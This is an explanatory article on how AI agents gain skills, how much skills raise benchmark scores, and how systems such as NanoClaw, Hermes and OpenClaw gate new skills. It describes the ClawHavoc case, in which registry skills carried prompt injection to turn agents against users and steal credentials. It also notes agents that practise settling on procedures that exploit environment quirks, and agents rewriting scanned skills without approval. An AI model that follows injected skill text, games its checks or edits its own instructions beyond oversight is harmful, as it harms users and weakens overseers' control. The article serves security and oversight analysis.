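# Human approval of new AI agent skills as a limit on capability growth

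## How deployed agents gain skills, and where a person can refuse

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. If you ask a chatbot how to rename four hundred files, it explains how. An agent using the same model can list the files, rename them, check the result and rename any it missed. The software around the model is called the harness. It gives the model tools, files and memory, runs the loop, and holds back actions that need permission. Anthropic makes this distinction in its own coding product, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

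After a developer releases a model, that version stays the same, but the harness reads files that people, and often the agent, can add or edit at any time. An agent can therefore fail at a job in the morning and do it in the afternoon with the same model, because somebody gave it a new skill in between. Many systems prompt a person for approval before adding a skill, usually for security. It is less clear whether the person's decision also controls how capable the agent becomes.

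### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic devised the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025, and several companies' agents now read it. Under Agent Skills' *Specification* the folder must contain one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Instructions follow, in whatever form the writer likes. An invented skill for filling in PDF forms might run, in full:

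```
---
name: fill-pdf-forms
description: Finds the blank fields in a PDF form and writes
  answers into them. Use when a task involves completing a form.
---
1. Run scripts/list_fields.py to get the name of every field.
2. Match each field to what the user has supplied. Ask about gaps.
3. Read forms.md before touching dates, signatures or tick boxes.
4. Save a new copy and leave the original alone.
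```

The harness loads skills in stages because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words). At startup the agent sees only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens per skill. If a task seems to match a description, the agent opens that SKILL.md and reads the rest, which the specification advises keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files in the folder only as it needs them. A hundred installed skills therefore use about 10,000 tokens at startup, roughly as many as two sets of instructions at the recommended maximum length.

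Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how Claude uses a real PDF skill. Claude receives the user's message along with the names and descriptions of its skills. It runs a command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, which points to a separate file on forms, and opens that file because the task involves a form. The skill's folder also holds a Python script that extracts every field from a form. Claude can run the script without reading either it or the PDF into its context window, so Anthropic considers the amount of material a skill can bundle effectively unbounded. A person who reads only the skill names and descriptions therefore sees what the agent sees at startup, which may be a small share of what the agent will later act on.

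Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) formally define a skill as a tuple, S = (C, π, T, R), in *SoK*, a February survey that examined 65 papers in detail. C, the applicability condition, is a function that takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill suits them and 0 if it does not. The policy π maps observations and the history so far to the next action, or to another skill. T, the termination condition, returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether it succeeded or failed. R is the interface through which an agent or another program calls the skill, and it consists of the skill's name, its parameters and what it returns. In the invented file above, the description corresponds to C, the numbered steps and the script to π, the saved copy to T, and the name to most of R. The match is rough, because nothing in a SKILL.md file computes a 1 or a 0; the model reads the description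 and judges whether the skill applies.

The definition separates a skill from a tool, which performs a single operation through a fixed interface. Jiang and colleagues compare a skill to a library routine and a tool to a system call. The definition also separates a skill from a plan, which an agent makes for one task and then discards. Others use the word more loosely. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) lists six things that researchers call skills, including programs, written lessons, SKILL.md folders and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter the model's behaviour. Adapters fall outside the case of an agent that improves while its model stays fixed. The SKILL.md folder is the kind a person is likely to see in an approval prompt.

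Such a folder mostly supplies know-how, meaning instructions and code that help an agent use the access it already has. Access is what the agent can reach, such as accounts, credentials, networks, connected services, computing power and money. The form-filling skill, for example, doesn't let the agent open any file it couldn't open before. In at least one way, though, a skill can also grant permission. The format includes an optional, still experimental field in which a skill's writer lists tools that the agent may run without further approval. Support for this field varies between agents.

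### From human authorship to self-evolving libraries

Jiang and colleagues group the ways an agent acquires skills into five modes, ordered from most to least human involvement. The first is human authorship, in which someone who knows the work writes the procedure down and registers it with the agent. Every skill takes a person's time to write, test and maintain, but someone is responsible for it and can check it before an agent relies on it. Many production systems, including Claude Code, depend on skills of this kind.

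Agents can also gain skills through distillation from demonstrations, in which software turns a record of someone doing a task into a reusable procedure. AppAgent, a system that operates phone apps, learned from its users' demonstrations. The record can instead come from a stronger agent or from the agent's own earlier successes, so a person may do the task only once, or not be involved at all. Generalising is difficult because the record shows one case, and the skill has to work for other cases of the same kind.

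In self-practice, an agent learns procedures by trial and error. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, proposes a task, attempts it, checks inside the game whether the attempt worked, and saves successful code to a library for later use. People built the game and the checks but take no part after that. Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent left to practise may settle on procedures that exploit a quirk of its environment instead of doing the task.

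The mode called curriculum and feedback orders tasks by difficulty and adds a signal about how each attempt went. The signal may come from a person, from another model acting as judge, or from a reward model that has learned human preferences. The last mode uses meta-skills, which are skills for making other skills. A meta-skill might review an agent's failures, identify the missing ability and write candidate skills to provide it. With automatic quality checks, a meta-skill can enlarge a library without human involvement. Errors can also compound, because a flawed skill may be used to build the next one.

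The ranking is only approximate. The survey places feedback below practice, but corrections from people take more human time than Voyager's practice does, and distillation can run entirely on the records of other agents. The general direction still holds, and it affects how much an approval adds. An expert who has written a skill for her own agent gains little from a prompt asking her to approve it, since she has already decided what it should contain. But when a library grows by itself, the prompt may be the only time anyone learns that the skill exists.

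Jiang and colleagues treat downloading a stranger's skill as a channel of distribution rather than one of the five modes, because a skill made in any of the five ways can be distributed by download. These skills usually come from a registry, a catalogue from which anyone can install published skills. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, for example, lets users install a skill with a single command. Some agents use both self-written and downloaded skills. OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, encourages agents to extend themselves by writing code and also has a community registry, ClawHub, which grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch. Skills from either source can run with full access to the user's system.

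### Installing, writing, remembering, connecting

A person may be able to approve or refuse an agent's new skills at four points, which software does not always treat alike. The most familiar is installation, when files arrive from outside, and consent at this point is called install approval. pnpm's *Agent Skills* explains that pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, makes no skill available to an agent until a person approves the package that contains it. That approval also covers every skill in every later version. The practice has spread beyond programming. Users of Slackbot, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, can copy a skill from another company through a link, and Slack gives administrators separate switches for accepting skills from outside and for sharing them.

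An agent can also create or edit a skill itself instead of installing one, and a person's consent before the result takes effect is called write approval. Claude Code's command for verifying that a program works is a small example. Anthropic explains that when the command has to build and run an application without recorded instructions, it writes the steps that worked into a SKILL.md file, which later runs and other agents follow. If the file is saved at the top level of a project, the new skill replaces the one that came with the product. A check on incoming packages would miss the new skill because the agent wrote it rather than installing it.

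Agents also keep memory. In Claude Code, a file called CLAUDE.md holds standing notes that Claude sees in every session, whereas Claude uses a skill only when a task calls for it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two by content, with memory recording what happened and a skill recording how to act. In practice they overlap. Anthropic advises users to add a convention or command to CLAUDE.md once Claude has got it wrong twice, and a corrected command records how to act. Someone who reviews new skills but not the memory file could therefore miss an instruction they would have reviewed had it been written as a skill.

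The last point at which a person can refuse is when an agent is connected to a new service, such as a calendar, a customer database or an online shop. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic launched in 2024, in which a program called an MCP server gives an agent tools for working with an outside system. At first, connecting a server gave the agent access and little else. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, writes in its account of an MCP working group that a server lets an agent act, but the agent may still lack the operational knowledge to do so efficiently. The group proposed that servers come with instructions for using them.

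Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced in November that Claude supports, in public beta, MCP servers that publish skills next to their tools. The skills change whenever the server does, and the user has nothing separate to install. The feature is on by default for individual subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, but an administrator has to enable it on Team plans. The online-shop platform Shopify uses it to help Claude design and update a merchant's whole store. Plugins have a similar effect because they can bundle skills and MCP servers into a single installable unit. A user who agrees to give Claude access to a shop also agrees to the skills that come with it, including any the shop's operator adds later.

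### Two reasons to ask

Designers who require a person's approval for new skills usually want to keep out malicious or faulty code. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack known as ClawHavoc, in which security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills on the ClawHub registry. The skills came from twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677 of them. The attackers copied popular skills under nearly identical names. The main payload stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that give programs access to paid AI services, and 91 per cent of the malicious skills also carried text meant to turn the agent against its user. Careless code was more common than malicious code. An audit by the security company Snyk found at least one security flaw in 36.8 per cent of all the skills on the registry.

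To address this danger, Anthropic advises users to install skills, including the PDF skill, only from sources they trust. Otherwise, users should first read the bundled files and check for code dependencies and instructions that would connect Claude to unfamiliar network addresses. Jiang and colleagues propose a system with four tiers of permission. In the lowest tier, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. In the second, it can read the instructions. In the third, it can act on them under supervision or inside a sandbox (an environment closed off from the rest of the machine). In the fourth, it can act without asking each time, within limits set in advance. A skill moves up by behaving reliably, and a single safety violation moves it back down. Because the tiers are based on trust, a skill that made an agent far more capable would still reach the top tier if it never misbehaved.

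The other reason to require approval is to let a person decide how capable the agent may become. When a company tests an agent before deployment, it tests only the skills the agent has at that time. Jiang and colleagues cite benchmark evidence that skills written or chosen by experts can raise success rates substantially, so each added skill makes the agent somewhat different from the one the company tested. A person might want a say in that change even if none of the available skills were malicious.

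The PDF skill shows how one reason for refusing can apply without the other. When Anthropic introduced it, the company wrote that Claude already understood PDFs well but could do little to alter them, and the skill let it fill in forms. Suppose an insurance office uses an agent to summarise incoming claims for the staff, and the manager considers installing this skill. She reviews it as Anthropic recommends. She knows who wrote it, the script extracts fields from a file on the office's own machine, and nothing in the folder contacts an outside address. On security grounds she should accept it, but she may still refuse because a completed form commits the office to something and she wants a member of staff to fill in each one. She never needed a rule about this before, because the agent was bad at forms. Even a careful security review would not have raised her objection, because it doesn't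 depend on any flaw in the skill.

Her refusal keeps one folder off the office's machines, but the agent still has the claims, the model and whatever tools the script would have used. It is therefore unclear whether refusing a skill keeps the agent less capable.

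## How much capability a skill adds

What a refusal costs an agent depends on how much the refused skill would have added. Researchers measure this by running the same agent with the skill and without it. Write the agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks as P(M, H, K, A), where M is the model, H the harness, K the know-how and A the access. Uplift, or U, is the change in P when somebody changes K and leaves the other three alone. If K′ stands for the old know-how plus one new skill, then

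U = P(M, H, K′, A) − P(M, H, K, A)

The formula shows what a tester has to hold fixed, though it makes no prediction. Suppose a company installs a skill for matching invoices to orders in the same week that it switches to a newer model, and the agent goes from finishing half the invoices to finishing three quarters. The company has changed K and M together, so it can't tell how many of the 25 points came from the skill. It also can't assume that another company would see the same gain, because U may differ for every combination of model, harness and access.

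### The same tasks with and without skills

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured uplift for 18 pairings of a model with a harness. Their benchmark has 87 tasks across eight domains, including tasks such as filling in a court form and picking out earthquakes in seismic records. They estimate that a human specialist would need one to four hours for each of 53 tasks and more than four hours for each of another 28. Each task comes with a folder of curated skills.

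For every configuration and task, the team ran the agent three times with the folder and three times without it, for a total of 9,396 runs. Each run started in a fresh container, a closed-off software environment holding the task's files, and the instructions and data were the same in both conditions. A script, rather than a model, then tested the agent's output, for example by checking whether a calculated distance fell within a set tolerance.

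Such a test would be worthless if the skills gave away the answers, so Li and colleagues required each skill to teach how to solve a class of problems and rejected submissions whose skills contained expected outputs or the exact commands that solve the task. The instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to recognize from a skill's description that it fits the task.

Curated skills raised the mean pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and all 18 configurations improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the largest was 25.7, for GLM 5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The mean pass rates include a little partial credit. The share of runs that passed outright rose by nearly as much, from 31.3 to 47.7 per cent.

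An agent that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain, g = (P′ − P) / (1 − P), where P and P′ are the pass rates without and with skills. This is the net share of failures that the skills removed. The pass rate of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, rose from 46.8 to 66.5 per cent, a gain of 19.7 points. Without skills it failed 53.2 per cent of the time, so g = 19.7 / 53.2, or about 37 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands gained more points, 23.2, but it started at 26.9 per cent, so its g is only 32 per cent. The average g over the 18 configurations is 25.5 per cent.

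The gains differ by domain as follows, averaged over all 18 configurations.

| Domain | Uplift (points) | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | +24.1 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | +15.7 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | +14.2 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 9 |
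| Office and white-collar work | +12.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 14 |
| Software engineering | +11.6 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | +9.7 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the order to what models have already learned. Training data covers software and mathematics thoroughly, so a skill in those domains repeats more of what the model knows. They also caution against drawing general conclusions from the cybersecurity and media rows, which rest on few tasks. The cybersecurity gain comes from two of the seven tasks, detecting an intrusion and auditing software dependencies, which gained 81.5 and 59.3 points. Their combined gain of about 141 points exceeds the total of 132 for all seven, so the other five got slightly worse on balance. Across the whole benchmark, ten of the 87 tasks supply nearly half of the total uplift, and 13 tasks went worse with skills than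 without.

Some of the most useful skills contain very little. One task asks the agent to work out from streamflow records which river stations are at risk of flooding. Agents without the skill used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. The skill named the log-Pearson type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard choice, and gave the function calls for fitting it. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent. Presumably the models' training data already covered that distribution, and they only needed to be told that this task calls for it.

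A skill can also lead an agent to a worse method. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the same 87 tasks on three models in each of three harnesses. One task is to schedule exams, and its skills steer agents towards integer programming, a heavyweight optimisation method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved the task in all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three runs with them. In one of the runs with skills, it wrote the integer program wrongly, corrected it, and spent the remaining time debugging the search. With the same skills and harness, GPT-5.5's solver also stopped before finishing in one run, but the model switched to a simpler method that the task allowed and passed.

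Skills raised the overall pass rate in all nine of Cheng and colleagues' configurations, by between 4.6 and 19.5 points. On 32 of the 87 tasks, however, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. The measured gain also depends on the details of the experiment. Cheng and colleagues found a gain of 11.9 points for GPT-5.5 in Codex, while Li and colleagues found 19.7 with the same benchmark, harness and model.

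### A weaker model with skills against a stronger one without

In OpenHands, without skills, GPT-5.5 passed 51.5 per cent of SkillsBench and GLM 5.1 passed 32.7 per cent. Curated skills raised GLM 5.1's score to 58.4 per cent, a gain of 25.7 points, which is more than the 18.8-point gap between the two models without skills. Five other models in the same harness also scored higher with skills than GPT-5.5 did without them. GPT-5.5 with skills was still well ahead of all six, at 67.3 per cent.

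A model's test score without skills describes an agent that uses the model only until someone adds relevant skills. For example, if a rule required extra safeguards for any agent that scored above 50 per cent on these tasks, it would cover one of the 18 configurations when they are tested without skills and eleven when they are tested with the curated skills. The only difference is a folder of text and scripts that a user could add in a minute.

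Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks on which skills help, and they call their result an optimistic scenario. Reviewers rejected submissions that showed no measurable difference with and without skills. The skills came from the best quarter of those the team rated, with a mean quality of 10.1 out of 12, against 6.2 for published skills in general. An office manager who wants to predict what a typical download will do for her staff should therefore expect a smaller gain. A tester who wants to know how capable an agent could become after release should use good skills that fit the task, because users will look for such skills.

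Skills don't always help weaker models catch up. In Cheng and colleagues' runs with the OpenCode harness, skills widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 10.7 to 19.2 points. In Codex, the Qwen model passed 2.3 per cent of tasks without skills and 6.9 per cent with them. Written instructions don't help a model much unless it can carry out the procedure, so P depends on M and K jointly rather than being the model's own score plus a fixed bonus for skills.

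Newer models still gain from skills. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), an independent rerun that the evaluation company updated in November, reports uplifts of 17.6 to 25.4 points across ten models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest with skills, at 69.8 per cent, and cost nine cents per test. The evidence is mixed on whether uplift shrinks as models absorb more know-how in training. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points in OpenHands and its successor, Opus 4.8, gained 8.4. Among Gemini's Flash models, the newer version gained more. Version 3.5 gained 7.1 points in Li and colleagues' runs, and version 3.7 gained 21.0 in Vals AI's.

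### When the agent has to find the skill itself

SkillsBench gives the agent a few relevant skills. In ordinary use, an agent may have to search a registry, which may have no skill written for its task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues tested how much of the uplift remains. They collected 34,198 published skills and ran 84 tasks from an earlier version of SkillsBench under progressively less ideal conditions. The table gives the pass rates in per cent.

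| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills for the task | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Five skills it found by search, with the curated ones in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Five skills it found by search, with the curated ones removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain from skills fell from 15.8 points to 4.7 and then to 3.0. Kimi and Qwen ended up scoring slightly lower than they did without skills, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models spent effort on unhelpful instructions.

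Agents lost some of the benefit of skills by not opening them. Claude passed 55.4 per cent of the tasks when the researchers instructed it to load every curated skill. When they left the choice to Claude, it passed 51.2 per cent and opened all the curated skills in only 49 per cent of runs. Adding irrelevant skills to the folder, for a total of five, cut the pass rate to 43.5 per cent and the share of runs in which Claude opened every curated skill to 31 per cent. Agents also lost some of the benefit when they had to search for skills, because even with the best search method, the top five results contained on average only about two thirds of the curated skills for a task. When the researchers removed the curated skills from the collection, Claude opened any skill in just 16 per cent of runs.

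Li and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that finding the skill usually isn't the bottleneck. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened a task's skills in 259 of 261 runs. But everything in the task's folder is relevant in their set-up, and some configurations still opened a skill in only about half of their runs. The paper's uplift figures therefore measure the effect of making a skill available, and the effect of following one could be larger.

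The two teams also disagree about how specific SkillsBench's skills are to its tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that many of them amount to a solution guide. In one flood-detection task, for example, the three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds, and supply code for counting flood days. Li and colleagues point to their audit for leaked answers and their rule that contributors write skills independently of the benchmark. Both descriptions can be true of the same skills. A hydrologist who does this job every week would write down just those three things and could reuse them each time, but they would be too specific for nearly everyone else. Her agent's results would be close to the curated result, while those of an agent that downloads the nearest match from a stranger would be closer to the third row of the table.

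Tests of published skills also often found small gains or none. Cheng and colleagues took the 23 tasks that come with a single skill and replaced that skill with each of the five most relevant ones from public registries. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 13.1 points from the benchmark's own skill and between 1.4 and 7.2 from the replacements. Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode did worse with three of the five replacements than with no skill. *SkillSeek* (2026) cites a software engineering test of 49 public skills in which 39 left the pass rate unchanged and only seven produced meaningful gains.

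Choosing skills better recovers part of the loss. Cheng and colleagues used a model to break each task into its required steps and score each candidate skill by how many of those steps it supported. Picking the highest-scoring skill raised the pass rate by 4.4 to 5.8 points over picking the most relevant one. For a task on cleaning laboratory data, for example, the most relevant skill converted between units that the user already knew. The highest-scoring skill also helped the agent spot values in the wrong unit and drop incomplete records.

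Liu and colleagues let the agent adapt the skills it had retrieved. The agent attempted the task with them, noted what had worked, and wrote a new set of skills for a fresh attempt. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent when the collection included the curated skills, but made no useful difference when it didn't (38.4 to 37.9 per cent). They conclude that rewriting makes good skills more useful but can't supply what is missing. They repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark of command-line work whose designers did not have skills in mind. Claude's pass rate was 57.7 per cent without skills, 61.4 with retrieved skills, and 65.5 after rewriting them. Some of the last gain may come from practice, since the agent had already attempted the same task once.

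Given these results, which skills a person installs matters more than how many. Most skills in a registry would add little to a given agent on a given day, but a well-matched one can add a great deal. A user who picks such a skill and tells the agent to use it has already done the searching and selecting that agents often fail at.

### Making an outcome easier and making it possible

Whether a jump from 1.9 to 68.5 per cent is a new ability depends on what the agent could have done before. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn which actions bring reward, has an exact way to state this question. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) considers an agent that moves between states by choosing among basic actions, and defines an option as a triple (I, π, β). I is the set of states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π gives the probability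 of each basic action while the option runs, and β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. For example, opening a door is an option that can start wherever the agent faces a closed door, runs through gripping, turning and pulling, and ends when the door is open. The three parts correspond closely to the applicability condition, policy and termination condition in Jiang and colleagues' definition of a skill.

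Sutton, Precup and Singh's main example is a grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways. The agent's basic actions move it one square at a time. They then add options that take the agent from any square in a room to one of that room's hallways. With these, a planner can work out a route room by room instead of square by square, which takes far fewer rounds of calculation. The agent can still reach only the squares it could reach before. In general, any sequence of options can be broken down into a sequence of basic actions. An agent that keeps its basic actions can therefore achieve the same best result with or without options, though options change how hard that result is to find.

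An agent on a computer can take the basic actions that its harness allows, such as running a command, editing a file or requesting a web page. A script in a skill runs commands that the agent could have run itself, but it still helps, partly by making the agent more reliable. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. It finishes the job about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power 20). If a script handles 15 of those steps in one call that works 99 per cent of the time, the success rate rises to about 77 per cent, although the agent has gained no new actions.

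Before accepting a task into SkillsBench, Li and colleagues required a reference solution that passed every test inside the task's container, so a solution existed whether or not the agent had the skills. On four of the ten tasks with the largest gains, agents without skills scored zero in all 54 runs, while agents with skills scored between 55.6 and 81.5 per cent. The task with the largest gain went from one success in 54 runs to 51. If runs were independent, an agent without skills would need about 155 tries at that task to have the same chance of at least one success as a single run with skills, and it would also have to recognise which try had worked. A zero without skills can therefore mean that the agent has not found a solution, and a page of instructions may be all it needs.

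Skills sometimes also lower the cost per success. Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands cost $22.70 per run without skills and $14.02 with them. Because its pass rate also rose, its cost per success roughly halved, from about $50 to $26. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost per run in the same harness more than doubled with skills.

The framework is less useful for secrets. Formally, an agent can "reach" any outcome that some sequence of keystrokes would produce, including logging in to a stranger's bank account by happening to type the right password. A more practical test is whether a competent person with the agent's computer and permissions could have done the job without the new installation. That person could write the PDF skill's script, so the skill adds know-how. A server that connects the agent to a shop's order system adds access, because the person could not connect unless the shop accepted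 the connection. A skill folder that contains a working password also adds access, whatever its format.

Many installations change both know-how and access. For example, a plugin might bundle a connection to an online shop with instructions for running the shop. Suppose the agent's success rate at updating the shop is zero with neither, zero with the instructions alone, 40 per cent with the connection alone and 80 per cent with both. In the notation above, the instructions have no uplift under the old access A and 40 points under the new access A′. A test of the instructions in a closed container would have shown no uplift. The uplift of a skill can therefore grow long after somebody approved it, when the agent gains access to something the skill explains. Withholding access can also keep know-how from being useful.

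### Dangerous tasks and larger libraries

The benchmarks measure ordinary work. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, a June 2026 survey, compares several of them, and their tasks include repairing software in real repositories and answering cloud-support tickets. In SkillsBench's seven cybersecurity tasks, agents patch known flaws, detect intrusions and stolen data, audit dependencies and set up fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs to find bugs. None requires the agent to break into a system. The 18.9-point uplift on these tasks came from two of them and is weak evidence of how much a skill would help an attacker.

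A skill could plausibly help a model with a dangerous task, because uplift in SkillsBench was largest where models lacked specialised procedures. A developer that removes dangerous procedures from training data deliberately creates such a gap, and a skill could fill it. But the large gains came from high-quality skills, and few people can write a good one for a rare and dangerous craft. A model may also refuse to follow it. Testers can check whether skills help in a particular dangerous-capability evaluation by running it with and without relevant skills, as Li and colleagues did in their tests.

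They also acknowledge that they did not compare curated skills with irrelevant text of the same length. Some of the 16.6 points might therefore come from simply having more text, although agents that wrote their own skills in a diagnostic run did worse than with none, which suggests that extra text is not enough. The tasks take place in a command-line environment, so the figures may not carry over to agents that use graphical programs or to work that lasts for weeks.

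The effect of many skills together is harder to estimate. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, tasks with two or three gained 19.0, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Compact skills added 19.0 points, standard-length skills 21.5, and the longest 0.7, though only five tasks had skills that long. Li and colleagues suspect that surplus material distracts the agent or gives it conflicting advice. These comparisons are between different tasks, and those with many skills may differ in other ways. No task has more than seven skills, so the benchmark can't show what happens to an agent with several hundred.

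Cheng and colleagues did hold the task fixed. On the 41 tasks with at least three skills, they kept every skill unchanged and varied only a short set of instructions on how to combine them. The most detailed version listed each use of a skill, the file it should produce and the later steps that depended on that file. Compared with a plain request to use the skills, it raised the pass rate by 6.5 points for two configurations and by 11.4 for the third. On a task that involved reading the dates and totals from photographed receipts into a spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 failed all three runs under each simpler version and passed all three under the most detailed one, which made it save the scanned text and the extracted figures separately so that it could go back and correct them. A person who approved each skill separately would have seen the same folders under every version.

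## How approval works for installed and for self-written skills

Whether anyone looks at a skill's folder before an agent uses it depends largely on where the folder came from. Four systems have checks documented in enough detail to follow step by step. NanoClaw runs each agent in its own container and reaches people through messaging apps. pnpm, the JavaScript package manager, handles skills that arrive inside packages. Hermes Agent comes from the AI company Nous Research, and OpenClaw is the agent framework whose registry the ClawHavoc attackers filled with malicious skills. NanoClaw, pnpm and Hermes Agent all check outside material before use but have looser rules for skills an agent writes itself. OpenClaw's maintainers rewrote their rules for self-written skills several times during 2026.

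### Material from outside

Suppose a NanoClaw agent needs a program that reads text from scanned letters, and its container doesn't have one. The agent can't edit the file that configures the container. Under the rules NanoClaw last revised on 9 October 2026, it can instead send an install_packages request, which lists up to 20 packages and may give a reason. The packages come from apt, a source of Linux software, or npm, a source of JavaScript code. Software inside the container checks the package names. The host, the machine that runs the container, checks them again because it will insert them into a command. Only bare names get through, without version numbers or characters that could change what the command does.

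The request reaches an administrator as a card in a private message. The card names the agent, lists the packages, gives the agent's reason, and has buttons to approve, reject, or reject with a note. NanoClaw tries the administrators of that agent's group first, then global administrators, then owners, and sends the card to the first person it can reach. If it can't reach anyone, the request fails and the agent learns why. If the administrator approves, the host adds the packages to the agent's configuration, rebuilds the image (the template the container starts from) and shuts down the running container. The new container starts with a message that tells the agent to check the packages and report back to the user.

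Requests to connect an MCP server go through the same process. The card shows the server's command or web address, and after approval the container restarts without a rebuild. The agent writes a placeholder where the credential belongs, and a separate vault inserts the real one into outgoing requests. Requests for credentials use the same approval system, so an administrator can give an agent a service's tools but refuse it the login.

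NanoClaw's stated reason for the cards is protection against prompt injection, in which text planted in something an agent reads takes over its behaviour. A hijacked agent would ask for just this kind of expansion. But the agent can install JavaScript packages in its workspace for a single session without asking, and NanoClaw's instructions to the agent recommend this for one-off tasks. The administrator decides only whether those packages carry over to later sessions.

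With pnpm, a skill can arrive in a package that a developer wanted for its code. Since version 12.11.0, pnpm has searched a project's direct dependencies for skills during installation and listed any packages whose skills await approval. Unapproved skills don't block the installation. If the developer runs the approval command and agrees, pnpm records the decision in a settings file and links the skills into a folder where agents look for them. Removing the approval removes the links.

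The links point to files that pnpm has already downloaded with the package. Without approval there is no link, so an agent doesn't see the skill in its startup list, but it could still read the instructions if it opened the package's folder. pnpm asks for approval because an agent follows a skill in every session and may run its scripts, both of which a missing link normally prevents.

Hermes Agent relies more on automatic checks. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, as of 24 October 2026, a user can click an install button on a catalogue page, which opens a dialog showing the skill's name, source and destination. Once the user confirms, Hermes scans the whole bundle for threats such as data theft, prompt injection and destructive commands. How strictly it treats the findings depends on the source. Hermes always trusts the skills it ships with and gives the same built-in trust to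 optional skills from its own repository. Approved sources, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, get a more permissive policy than other sources. For any other source, a user who has reviewed a skill can use the command-line option --force to override a cautionary finding, but not a verdict of "dangerous".

The user has to trust a software project once before Hermes will load the skills that come with it. Updates can change a project's files, so Hermes scans each skill again when its contents change and hides any it classifies as dangerous. With NanoClaw's cards, the administrator approves a package by name rather than by its contents. The approval doesn't specify a version, so the administrator presumably gets whichever version the rebuild fetches.

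### Procedures the agent writes

NanoClaw's agents can edit their own memory and standing instructions without an approval card. NanoClaw's example is a user who asks the agent to remember a preference for short answers, but an agent could also record the 12 steps that got a difficult form accepted. Several nearby files, including the container's configuration, are read-only, so the limit on what the agent can edit doesn't depend on its cooperation. The edits it can make leave no approval trail. Anyone who wants to know what the agent has written must read the files, and can recover an earlier version only from a backup.

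Hermes treats the agent's ability to write skills as a main feature. Its system prompt asks the agent to save a skill when it works out a procedure worth repeating, finds a way past errors, or the user corrects it. A background review after a turn can also write skills. The setting that controls these writes, skills.write_approval, is false by default, so new skills take effect without a person's consent. According to Nous Research, the agent can also modify or delete any skill in its main folder, including those the user installed. The agent may therefore rewrite an installed skill after Hermes has scanned it, and then follow the new version. If the agent's process can write to a folder of skills that several tools share, its edits can reach those tools as well.

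A user who sets write approval to true changes what happens when the agent tries to save. Suppose the agent has worked out how to submit an expense claim and writes a skill for it. Hermes places the draft in a pending folder, where it survives a restart. The user can then do the following:

1. Type `/skills pending` to see a list of waiting changes, each with a one-line summary.
2. Type `/skills diff` with the change's identifier to see every line the agent wants to add or remove.
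3. Approve or reject that change, or do the same for everything in the list at once.

Nous Research chose staging because a skill is too long to review during a conversation. Approval also covers edits and deletions. Hermes cuts off long changes in messaging apps, so a user on a phone may have to switch to the command line to read them in full. Memory has its own approval switch, so turning on approval for skills does not stop the agent from writing the same steps to memory. Nous Research suggests write approval for secure environments, for small models that misjudge what they have learned, and for users who want to see what the agent saves.

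Another setting, separate from write approval, scans skills the agent writes for dangerous patterns. If only the scanner is on, a skill that passes needs no human review. Someone using write approval alone has to decide without scan results.

### OpenClaw from May to November 2026

OpenClaw's feature for self-written skills is called Skill Workshop. Its defaults moved from review in advance towards correction afterwards.

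| Documentation or release | What happened by default |
|---|---|
| 25 May | The feature was off. A user who turned it on got proposals that waited for approval. |
| 31 May | The agent drafted proposals on request, and a prompt appeared when it tried to apply one. |
| 15 July | The agent could apply its own proposal without a further prompt. |
| Version 2026.8.1 | New installations learned automatically. Upgraded ones kept their earlier setting. |
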